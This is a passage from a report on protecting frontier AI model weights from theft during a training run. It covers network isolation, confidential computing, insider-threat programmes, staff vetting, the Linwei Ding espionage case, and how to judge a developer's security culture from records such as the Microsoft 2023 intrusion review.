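A network with no outside connection has no outgoing traffic to limit, but software, data and repairs still have to get in, and mistakes with cables or settings can connect it to the outside. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a program inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact an internet address, so that the developer finds out if an attempt succeeds. A developer that has never run such a test doesn't know whether its network is isolated. The reviewer should ask for the test results, including what caused each break in isolation and how long it lasted.

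Isolation doesn't protect the weights from someone who already has access to the machine. A checkpoint can stay encrypted in storage, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever runs the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to keep the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip.

Before the weights arrive, the chip has to show that it is running approved software. It produces a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key installed at the factory. The system holding the weights sends them only if this fingerprint matches that of the approved version. Engineers call this remote attestation, which is different from the signed statements that companies make about their own security.

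RAND sets three conditions for using confidential computing to protect weights. The protected part of the chip must resist physical attacks, which AI chips didn't do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside that part and never leave it. The chip must run only code that the developer has checked and signed, and that code must return only the model's answers. A reviewer can test the last condition by asking an engineer to make a harmless change to the approved program and confirming that the changed program can't load dummy weights.

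Anthropic's whitepaper on confidential inference distinguishes AI chips with their own protected area from chips connected to a protected area on the computer's main processor. The SL5 draft calls for the AI chip to control its own protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that current chips can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations into a harmful one, so the limit on outgoing data is still needed with confidential computing.

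### Watching for insiders

Some people need access to the weights for their work, and technical controls can't tell whether they mean well. Developers therefore also set up insider threat programmes, which look for signs that an employee is stealing data or that someone else has taken over the employee's account. (Background checks before people get access are a separate safeguard.)

NIST's guidance, as reprinted in the SL5 draft, combines computer records with information about behaviour at work, because some insider crimes follow a long period of visible resentment or conflict with colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but in most cases colleagues apparently had nothing to report.

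One senior person should be responsible for the programme, with a team from security, human resources and the legal department. For example, an engineer's account might trigger an alert by requesting three checkpoints at 3 a.m. An analyst checks whether the engineer was on call. If there is no explanation, the analyst suspends the account's access to the weights, saves the logs and calls in the rest of the team. The lawyers decide which records the investigators may look at, and someone talks to the engineer, who may know nothing about the request. The team then restores access or takes the case further, and writes down why.

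Stopping a training run is much more expensive than suspending one account. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. Before the run begins, the developer should decide who may stop it without asking anyone, even in the middle of the night.

Most people who set off an alert will be innocent. If a company has 1,000 employees and one is a thief, a monthly check that wrongly flags 1% of honest employees will flag about ten of them each time, even if it also catches the thief. Employees would soon hate the programme if investigators treated every alert as an accusation.

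The programme also invades people's privacy. NIST warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns, and wants lawyers involved to keep the monitoring legal. The programme also damages trust. If employees think that complaining about a manager will mark them as disloyal, they will keep quiet and may also stop reporting security problems. The developer can limit these harms by telling staff what it monitors, monitoring only work systems and logging the investigators' own searches. RAND separately recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights, because this deters theft. The reviewer can judge most of this from anonymous case records.

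### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it had worked out whether the model needed them. The company's report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes several of more than 100 new security controls:

- An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically.
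- "Preliminary" limits restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.
- Company devices ran only approved software.
- Some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews.

In a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said that its limits on outgoing data were more specific to protecting weights, while many of its other controls followed established practice elsewhere. It said that working on the limits had also forced it to understand how data left its systems. It expected the limits to make theft very difficult only "over time". The announcement gave no figure for the limits, so a reviewer in 2025 would have had to ask for one.

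The standard's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders was also broader than it sounds, because the term meant anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Two-person approval made theft harder for these people too, but Anthropic didn't promise that it would stop them.

Anthropic's security standard covered corporate espionage teams. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That would be a demanding promise for a company that keeps weights in other companies' data centres. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. A reviewer should ask for evidence that these controls work, such as a record of every time a partner's staff entered the rooms or opened the machines.

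Anthropic also said it was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every large company has some, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it does. The reviewer should ask for the full list.

Anthropic has since listed preventing model theft as a priority in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its February 2026 risk report lists weight security among the protections for ASL-3 models. These documents help a reviewer decide what to ask, but the reviewer has to get the answers from the developer's own systems.

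### Questions with measurable answers

1. How many copies of each checkpoint will exist, and how much stored data does the inventory leave unexplained?
2. How many people, programs and AI agents can read the weights, and how many of them used that access in the past 30 days?
3. What share of access requests did the second person refuse, and how long did a typical approval take?
4. How many exceptions and emergency bypasses are open, and how old is the oldest?
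5. At the highest total rate the network allows, how many days would a tenth of the weights take to leave, and how many days does the security team need to notice and stop it?
6. How many minutes pass before a record of someone opening a checkpoint reaches a log that no administrator can change?
7. How many times did tests of the isolated network find a way out in the past year, and how long did each one stay open?
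8. How many insider alerts were there last year, how quickly did the team suspend access when it had to, and how many of the people involved had done nothing wrong?

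## Vetting the people who will have access

Alarms and output limits make the weights harder to steal, but some people still need enough access to train the model, and a few of them could do great damage. Vetting is how a developer decides whom to trust with that access and whether to keep trusting them. The chief executive in Nevo's example was 98% sure of each employee. A real executive would have to base that confidence on what the company learned about each person before and after hiring them.

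### From job application to loss of access

Suppose a developer wants to hire an engineer to maintain the storage for its checkpoints. It first has to confirm her identity. Anthropic warned investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and probably would again, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The developer then checks her history, including her past jobs, her degrees and any criminal record.

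Vetting also covers a person's finances and foreign ties. Heavy debts can make a bribe tempting, and a foreign government can threaten relatives who live under its control. Neither means that the person is disloyal. Just Security recommends that AI developers use the list of warning signs from US rules on exporting military technology. The list includes regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.

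The developer weighs all this against the job. Debts that wouldn't matter for someone in marketing might matter a great deal for someone who can copy a checkpoint. Similarly, under the US federal rule *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR), agencies put each national security post at one of three levels, depending on how much damage the person in it could do.

If the engineer gets the job, the developer has to repeat the checks, because people's debts, relationships and loyalties change. It also has to remove her access when she no longer needs it, even if nobody suspects her.

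### Four systems compared

Most companies do only the first part of this. The US government vets people who need classified information more thoroughly. According to a reference sheet from RAND (2026), its process starts with a questionnaire, followed by a background investigation, interviews and a decision. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) adds further checks for people who work with nuclear weapons or the material to make them. The draft SL5 standard proposes a private system with five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5.

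| | Who goes through it | What it checks | How often | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employment screening | Most new staff | Identity, right to work, past jobs, sometimes criminal record | Usually once | The employer |
| US security clearance | People who need classified information | Also finances, foreign ties and personal conduct | Before access, then continuing checks of records | The government |
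| Human Reliability Program | People with access to nuclear weapons or weapons-grade material | A clearance, plus health, behaviour, drugs and alcohol | At least every 12 months | A government official |
| SenL tiers | Everyone at a developer that adopts the standard | A long questionnaire, plus interviews for the top two tiers | Every 18 months at the bottom, every 13 at the top | The employer |

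A developer can't get security clearances for its staff on its own. A federal agency has to sponsor each person, and model weights normally aren't classified. Clearances are also limited to citizens. A Department of Defense directive allows non-citizen immigrants in private industry only a "limited access authorization".

The Human Reliability Program (HRP) keeps checking people because a reliable person can become unreliable. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, each person needs a clearance first. Every year, a supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them, and they take at least one unannounced drug test and one unannounced alcohol test. They must also report worrying behaviour in their colleagues and themselves. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* adds that anyone off sick for five working days in a row must see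 the programme's medical staff before returning to these duties.

An AI developer could easily copy one HRP rule. Before adding a new kind of post to the programme, a manager must consider whether stricter controls would make the vetting unnecessary and, if so, use those controls where practicable. For example, a researcher who uses the model through an output-limited server instead of accessing the weights directly can't take the whole model, so the developer can save its deepest checks for the few people who can.

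The SenL tiers are the closest thing to a clearance system that a private company could run by itself. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to put every post in a tier and reconsider the choice each year. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but checked only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. The obligations then grow with the access:

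| Tier | What staff agree to |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

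Private vetting may not be good enough against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the draft's screening rule, therefore offers a choice between a formal partnership, in which the government investigates staff, and the SenL tiers. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but may need new legislation.

The rechecks are also too far apart to protect a single training run. An employee who passes a check a month before a six-month run won't face another until after it ends, even at SenL-5. The reviewer could ask the developer to recheck everyone who can copy the weights shortly before the run and again halfway through. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for it. The reviewer should find out how many people will have provisional access on the first day.

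### Why most flagged people are innocent

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. It uses a test that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, the test flags 1.8 of the two malicious people and 99.9 of the 1,998 honest ones. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is therefore 1.8 ÷ 101.7, or less than 2%.

The test is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that an employee is malicious from one in 1,000 to about one in 57, which shows investigators where to look. But a developer that fired everyone the test flagged would, on average, lose 100 honest employees to remove fewer than two malicious ones. There would also be a 19% chance that at least one of the two malicious employees had passed the test.

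Further checks help separate malicious people from honest ones who failed the first test. If the developer gives everyone who failed a second test with the same error rates, about 1.6 malicious people and five honest ones will fail both. A third test reduces these figures to about 1.5 and 0.25, so about 85% of people who fail all three are malicious. But the chance that at least one of the two malicious employees gets through rises to 47%, because each has three chances to pass. These figures also hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If having a brother in Shanghai lowers a person's score on all three, the same honest people will keep failing.

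A flag should therefore start an inquiry and, for sensitive jobs, suspend access until the inquiry ends. Under the HRP, a supervisor with credible evidence that someone is unreliable must immediately stop that person's nuclear duties and keep them out of the area, even with an escort. The person gets the reason in writing within 24 hours and doesn't lose pay because of the removal. If the programme revokes their certification, they can request a hearing, with witnesses and a lawyer.

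The HRP also resolves any doubt against the employee. This is much easier to defend when an innocent person can keep their salary and do other work for a few weeks than it would be if every doubt ended a career. An AI developer could promise its staff the same protections, but it would need enough trained people to cover for anyone suspended, or managers would hesitate to suspend people in the middle of a run.

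Nobody knows the real error rates of vetting. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call personnel security an immature discipline that relies on customs and practices with little evidence behind them. Known spies are so rare that a company could never use its own staff to confirm that a test has a 90% success rate, so a reviewer should distrust any supplier who quotes such a figure.

Testing fewer people makes the errors more manageable. If only 20 people can copy the weights, the same test wrongly flags one of them on average, and the developer can investigate that case properly.

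### Spies who passed the checks

According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after they joined rather than infiltrating deliberately. A CIA article on the psychology of spying helps explain why. It describes three things that lead people to espionage: a vulnerable personality, a crisis in their life, and an opportunity to sell secrets safely. A check before hiring might reveal a vulnerable personality, but a crisis such as a divorce or gambling debts may come ten years later.

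History News Network's *Changing Profile of Spies on America* reported that Americans who began spying in the 1990s had a median age of 39. An employer's original check could be very old by then.

Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, drew on a Pentagon research centre's files about 173 people. The Washington Times (2008) described the 11 most recent cases in her study. Nine of those 11 spies had security clearances, and three of the nine had hidden part of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. Better checks might have caught those three, but there may have been nothing to find on the other six at the time. Two of the 11 were recruited, and the rest volunteered. Herbig warned that 11 cases were too few to establish trends.

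Given these figures, a reviewer can't treat a passed check as proof that someone will stay loyal. The figures don't prove that clearances fail, because anyone who spies with a clearance has by definition passed the vetting, and nobody can count the would-be spies it kept out.

Employers also often need outside help to catch spies. *Be Aware*, an article on how the US catches spies, says that about half of the people arrested for espionage who had held clearances were caught through information from inside the foreign intelligence service they spied for. An AI company has no agents inside those services, so it would depend on the government for such a warning.

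### Linwei Ding

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

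In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

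A check in 2019 could not have found a job offer Ding received in 2022. Later checks might have helped, depending on their timing. If Google had rechecked him every 18 months, as the SL5 draft proposes for its lowest tier, the checks would have fallen in May 2022, when the uploads were just beginning, and November 2023, after they had stopped. The top tier's 13-month interval would have put a check in August 2022, during the theft and soon after the talks about the job. But Ding kept his Chinese ventures secret, so a recheck that relied on his own answers would probably have missed them.

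The judge's ruling also matters for vetting because a programme that looks only for ties to foreign governments could miss someone who mainly wants to get rich. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The theft still went on for about a year, and a better-organised thief might have done more damage.

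### Whether to exclude foreign staff

Ding is a Chinese national, and cases like his lead some officials to favour excluding all foreign employees. Just Security cites a report that Trump administration officials had considered barring foreign staff from the most advanced models but left the idea out of the June executive order after companies objected.

The Commerce Department came close to imposing such a ban with its letter of 12 June, which led Anthropic to lock its own foreign employees out of two models. The letter relied on export law, which has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to their country. The withdrawal of the controls on 30 June applied only to those two models, so the department could impose similar controls on another developer.

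A week before the letter, the White House took a different approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which provides for voluntary partnerships with AI companies. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff, and the deadline for developing them was 3 October. The memorandum doesn't specify what kind of help, and it doesn't give AI staff clearances or change employment law. A reviewer should ask whether the developer has taken up the offer and what help it received.

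Just Security argues for vetting individuals. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and warns that banning foreign researchers would send talent to competitors abroad. Those researchers would also take their knowledge of training methods with them.

Companies that handle export-controlled technology already manage foreign staff through technology control plans, which set out who may see what and on what conditions. For AI developers, Just Security suggests checking most foreign employees only for immigration status and presence on government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts. Those who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something like a security clearance investigation.

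Citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, 65% of the American spies in Herbig's study were born in the United States. But the study covered only Americans, so it can't show whether foreign staff are a bigger risk. Foreign ties seem relevant, since six of the 11 recent spies had foreign relatives, close friends or business connections.

Whether vetting staff reduces the risk more than excluding foreigners depends on how many malicious people vetting catches. In an invented example, suppose 100 people have access to the weights, 40 of them foreign, and that 0.3% of foreign staff and 0.1% of other staff are malicious. The expected number of malicious people is 0.18. Excluding all 40 foreigners reduces it to 0.06. Vetting that catches 70% of malicious people in both groups reduces it slightly further, to 0.054, but if it also wrongly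 flags 5% of honest staff, that is about five people. If vetting catches only 30%, the expected number is 0.126, about twice as high as with exclusion.

The case for exclusion is strongest if vetting doesn't work well, and there is little evidence that it does. Individual vetting still looks better for most jobs, because exclusion doesn't reduce the risk from the other 60 people and may remove some of the developer's best engineers. A strict rule that applied only to the few people who can copy the full weights would remove far fewer engineers.

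Even with individual vetting, some foreign employees will need an export licence for controlled work, and the developer has to keep them away from that work until the licence arrives. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore accepts that developers may have to keep these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons-related information from a model.

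### What a private employer may do

Employment law limits how closely a company can copy government vetting. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that pays another firm for a background check must tell the applicant in writing and get their written permission. If it intends to reject them because of the report, it must first give them a copy. California, where most of the leading developers are based, has its own law on investigative reports, which requires employers to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the applicant request the report.

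These rules protect people from mistakes, but they can hinder a search for spies. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that companies shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate.

Discrimination law restricts what an employer can do with the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship. Both laws make exceptions for some government requirements, so Anthropic was in a stronger legal position when it obeyed the June letter than a developer would be if it excluded foreigners on its own initiative. A developer takes less legal risk if it asks everyone in the same job the same questions about debts, travel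 and outside work.

Parts of the HRP would also be hard to copy. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with narrow exceptions, and disability law allows medical examinations of current staff only if the examinations are related to the job and necessary for the business. A developer with 2,000 employees might be able to justify yearly psychological interviews for the 20 most sensitive posts, but could hardly justify them for everyone.

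Just Security proposes two ways around the disclosure problem. Congress could override the state rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs, or the government could do the counterintelligence checks, keep the evidence to itself and send the company only a recommendation. The FBI already does something similar for people who work with dangerous pathogens.

Under the second option, if about 98% of flagged people are innocent, as in the example above, many innocent people will lose access because of evidence that neither they nor their employer can see. An independent reviewer with permission to see the file should be able to hear their appeals.

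### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

Developers have started to recruit people who know how spies work. In November 2026, Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

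These hires should help, because few people in the technology industry have run a counterintelligence investigation. But they can't bring the government's files or legal powers with them. They may also have broad access to colleagues' records, so the developer has to vet and monitor them at least as carefully as it does the engineers.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that its vetting is strict. A reviewer can check a claim like that by choosing 15 names at random from the list of people who can read the weights and asking for their vetting files. Each file should show who confirmed the person's identity, how deep the checks went, who approved the access and when the next check is due. To protect employees' privacy, the reviewer could read the files on the developer's premises and take away only the totals.

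## Signs of an organisation's security culture

An engineer who has passed every background check may still copy a checkpoint to an ordinary server because the secure one is slow. Whether she does, and whether a colleague objects, depends on the company's security culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people follow security rules when doing so is inconvenient. The World Institute for Nuclear Security's *Nuclear Security Culture* describes it as the beliefs, understandings and practices that everyone from the board downwards brings to security.

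Security culture affects whether staff will follow the required controls months into a training run that is behind schedule. A reviewer who has to decide before the run can't observe this, but can find out what the company did the last time security conflicted with a deadline or another business goal.

### How the nuclear industry assesses culture

The 1986 Chernobyl accident led the nuclear industry to study its safety culture, and work on security culture later followed the same model. In 2017, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a method for measuring security culture, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*.

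The deepest layer of the IAEA's model consists of beliefs, above all that a credible threat exists and that security matters. Above it are the principles that leaders claim to follow. The top layer is what an outsider can see, which the IAEA divides into 30 characteristics: 17 management systems, eight kinds of leadership behaviour and five kinds of staff behaviour. Assessors cannot observe beliefs directly, so they infer them from the top layer. For example, a plant might limit how long a broken security camera can wait for repair. If staff meet that limit even when they are behind schedule, they probably believe that someone might exploit the gap.

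The IAEA recommends combining several methods of assessing security culture because each has weaknesses. Anonymous surveys reach many people but don't reveal the reasons for their answers. Interviews can, if people trust the interviewer. Documents show what managers intended and which incidents keep recurring. Observation shows what people do, but they behave differently when someone is watching. The IAEA therefore considers older records of behaviour often more reliable than observations made during a well-publicised assessment. It grades the results red, yellow or green, because a precise score could mislead.

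In one of the IAEA's case studies, staff disagreed about whether their organisation clearly valued security. The assessors first suspected a split between security staff and everyone else, or between old and new employees, but interviews ruled out both. The assessors concluded that managers communicated badly and that senior people didn't set an example. The IAEA says this can happen when an organisation has a tradition of letting senior staff and important visitors skip time-consuming checks. Everyone else may conclude that the checks don't matter.

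The IAEA designed the method mainly for organisations that assess themselves, and it requires voluntary participation and confidential answers so that people will be frank. If a reviewer can stop a training run, employees have a reason to tick "agree" whatever they think, because a bad survey result could delay the run by months. The reviewer should therefore rely more on records made for other purposes before the review began.

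### How Microsoft's culture failed

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, investigated the breach and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

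The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret Microsoft uses to create the digital passes that prove someone has logged in. With it, they could make passes for other people's accounts. Like model weights, a signing key is data, so a thief can copy it without the owner noticing.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced consumer-account keys by hand and infrequently, then stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to this process in 2021. It hadn't yet moved consumer accounts to the automatic system it used for business accounts, and it had no alarm for old keys. The 2016 key should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business accounts too.

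Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. An AI developer faces a similar choice between speed and security when its secure checkpoint store slows down a run.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. The department had built an alert using logs that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report on the break-in, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the signing key they used.

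The board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors.
2. It relied on a customer to notice the theft.
3. It lacked controls that other cloud companies had.
4. In 2021, it let an employee from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
5. It was slow to correct false public statements about the incident.
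6. A different state's hackers broke into its systems in a separate incident, which it disclosed in January 2024.
7. Its products are so important that it has to meet the highest standards.

The last is a reason to expect more of Microsoft and isn't evidence about how its people behave. The fifth is more revealing than it looks. In September 2023, Microsoft published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory that software saves when it fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the board in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had called the errors "not material", but the board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause of the leak couldn't judge their own risk.

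It is easy to find a bad culture after a disaster, and the board conceded that any one of these failings might be understandable. Its verdict is more convincing because it compared Microsoft with other companies. After hackers attacked Google in 2009, for example, Google redesigned its login systems and automated key replacement where it could, and Microsoft could have done the same.

### What Microsoft changed

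In his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), Microsoft's president Brad Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had cited. He said the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security work and appointed deputy security chiefs to oversee its engineering teams. He also said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken personal responsibility for security.

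A memo telling staff to put security first is weak evidence of what they will do. In *Prioritizing security above all else* (Nadella, 2024), Microsoft's chief executive told all staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "Do security." Bill Gates had sent Microsoft's staff much the same message in 2002, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company had since drifted away from it.

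Tying executives' pay to security could be stronger evidence. Microsoft's board approved a plan to do this in part, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers question Microsoft president over security culture that enabled recent hacking incidents* (2024). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a 50% cut to one part of his pay, but Fortune (2024) reported that his total pay still rose by more than $30 million that year. A reviewer should ask what share of total pay an executive would lose for missing a security target.

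By July 2026, three objectives of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI) had reached their targets, three were close and 12 had made significant progress, according to the company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed mandatory security training. That figure mostly measures how well the company follows up with people who haven't done the training. The use of phishing-resistant login, which now covers 99.97% of user-device pairs, is more informative because it describes how people work every day.

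### Seven signs a reviewer can check

The following signs adapt the IAEA's indicators and the lessons of the Microsoft case to a training run.

| Sign | Record to ask for | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The security chief can delay a run | Dated decisions about past runs and launches, including arguments the chief lost | Cite a delay that late chips would have caused anyway |
| Exceptions are few and short | The log of exceptions, with each renewal linked to the original | Close an old exception and open an identical one |
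| Staff fix known faults quickly | The full list of faults, including those still open | Downgrade a fault so that its deadline no longer applies |
| Exercises lead to repairs | Complete reports of recent exercises, and proof of each repair | Warn staff in advance or choose an easy scenario |
| Staff report their own mistakes | Staff reports, compared with incidents that logs revealed | Add trivial reports to raise the total |
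| People can raise concerns safely | Their complaints, the replies, and their later pay, promotions and departures | Pay people to leave quietly |
| Executives follow the rules | Executives' access logs and any exemptions | Write an exemption into the rules, so that nothing counts as a breach |

If a security chief has never delayed anything, she may lack the authority to do so, or engineers may be fixing problems before she has to step in. The reviewer can find out which by asking for a few examples of her written objections and checking what happened after each one.

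Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys was in effect an exception with no end date, so nobody had to reconsider it. A company can avoid this by making every exception expire after 30 days, but renewals can hide how long a gap has been open. If staff renew one exception 11 times and log each renewal as new, the log will contain 12 exceptions of 30 days each, even though the gap has been open for 360 days.

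An average repair time can hide the worst faults if it counts only completed repairs. Suppose a developer found 40 serious faults last year, fixed 30 of them in an average of six days, and still has ten open after an average of 200 days. The developer could truthfully report an average repair time of six days. If the reviewer includes the open faults at their current age, the average is about 55 days and rising. Microsoft's 2016 key was more than two years overdue for retirement when the hackers used it, and it wouldn't have appeared in any average of completed repairs.

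The most useful thing to look for in reports of security exercises is a weakness that appears more than once. The IAEA also advises paying special attention to nights and weekends, when fewer people are present. If every exercise took place on a weekday morning, the reviewer could ask for one at night or on a weekend.

A fall in the number of mistakes reported could mean that staff make fewer mistakes or that they are more afraid to admit them. Comparing reports with logs helps to tell which. Suppose logs show 50 serious mistakes in each of two years. In the first year, staff had already reported 35 of the 50 (70%), but in the second they had reported only ten (20%). Staff have become much less open, even if the total number of reports has gone up because managers encouraged people to report trivial things. The IAEA suggests that managers respond to errors by asking what went wrong rather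 than who was wrong.

Numbers are less useful for judging how a developer treats employees who raise security concerns, because few people raise them. Suppose 12 employees did so and four left within a year, at a company where 15% of staff leave each year. Retaliation could explain the departures, but there is about a 9% chance that four or more of the 12 would have left anyway. The reviewer therefore has to read the individual cases and, where possible, talk to the people who left. If they signed agreements not to criticise the company, they may be unable to answer, so the developer should release them from those agreements for the review.

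**Executives.** The reviewer can check whether the chief executive and a few other senior people used the same physical keys and went through the same approvals and training as everyone else. This takes an afternoon, and other employees probably already know whether they did.

### Whether good culture prevents theft

The IAEA states that most security lapses result from human failings, and that a defective culture is behind most of them. It gives no figures, and accepts that the benefits of assessing culture may be hard to quantify in the short term. The Microsoft case can't settle whether the IAEA's claim is true, because a study of one hacked company can't show how many companies with the same habits were not hacked.

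A proper test would measure security culture at many companies and then count the break-ins. Even then, the effect would be hard to see. Suppose that each year hackers break into 10% of companies with a poor culture and 5% of those with a good one, which would be a large difference. In a one-year study of 20 companies of each kind, the good group would still have about a 39% chance of having at least as many break-ins as the poor one. There are fewer than 40 frontier AI developers, so any useful figures would have to come from other industries.

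A reviewer should therefore use these signs to decide where to look harder. A long list of old exceptions is a good reason to search for extra copies of the weights. A friendly, open workplace doesn't make up for having no limit on outgoing data.

### What the public can see at AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic public comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. One area, governance and accountability, covers company structure, whistleblowing policies and how companies treat people who report problems. In this area, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

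These grades cover AI safety in general, so they provide little evidence about weight security. Four of the companies didn't answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain any low grades they received. The institute's comments are more useful. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. If a company's leaders can overrule its safety experts, a reviewer should ask whether they can overrule the security chief too. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

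OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is better evidence that security can delay research. But it followed a serious incident, and it doesn't show that the security chief could have ordered a delay against the chief executive's wishes.

OpenAI also runs large security exercises. In a recent "sprint", it assigned more than 250 people to find and fix faults with the help of its latest models, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would join the next one. Bringing in outsiders is a good sign, since they have less reason to overlook awkward problems. A large number of faults would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect past neglect or better tools for finding them. The reviewer should ask how many faults from the earlier sprint are still open.

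Hale (2026) reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that the company is also raising its bug bounties, the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The increase probably means that the company wants to hear about its flaws. But outsiders can report only flaws in systems they can reach, which shouldn't include a well-protected checkpoint store. The time the company took to fix flaws after valid reports is a better sign of its culture than the size of the reward.

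Accounts from staff are the hardest public evidence to judge, because outsiders usually hear only part of the story. Reuters, citing five people familiar with OpenAI, reported that employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). A former Microsoft employee claimed that the company had ignored his warnings about a weakness that later led to the SolarWinds hack of 2020 (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith acknowledges past security failures, outlines new initiatives*, 2024). A reviewer with access to the company's files can read the original warning, see who answered it and when, and check whether anyone fixed the problem.

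## Where stated security and actual security have differed

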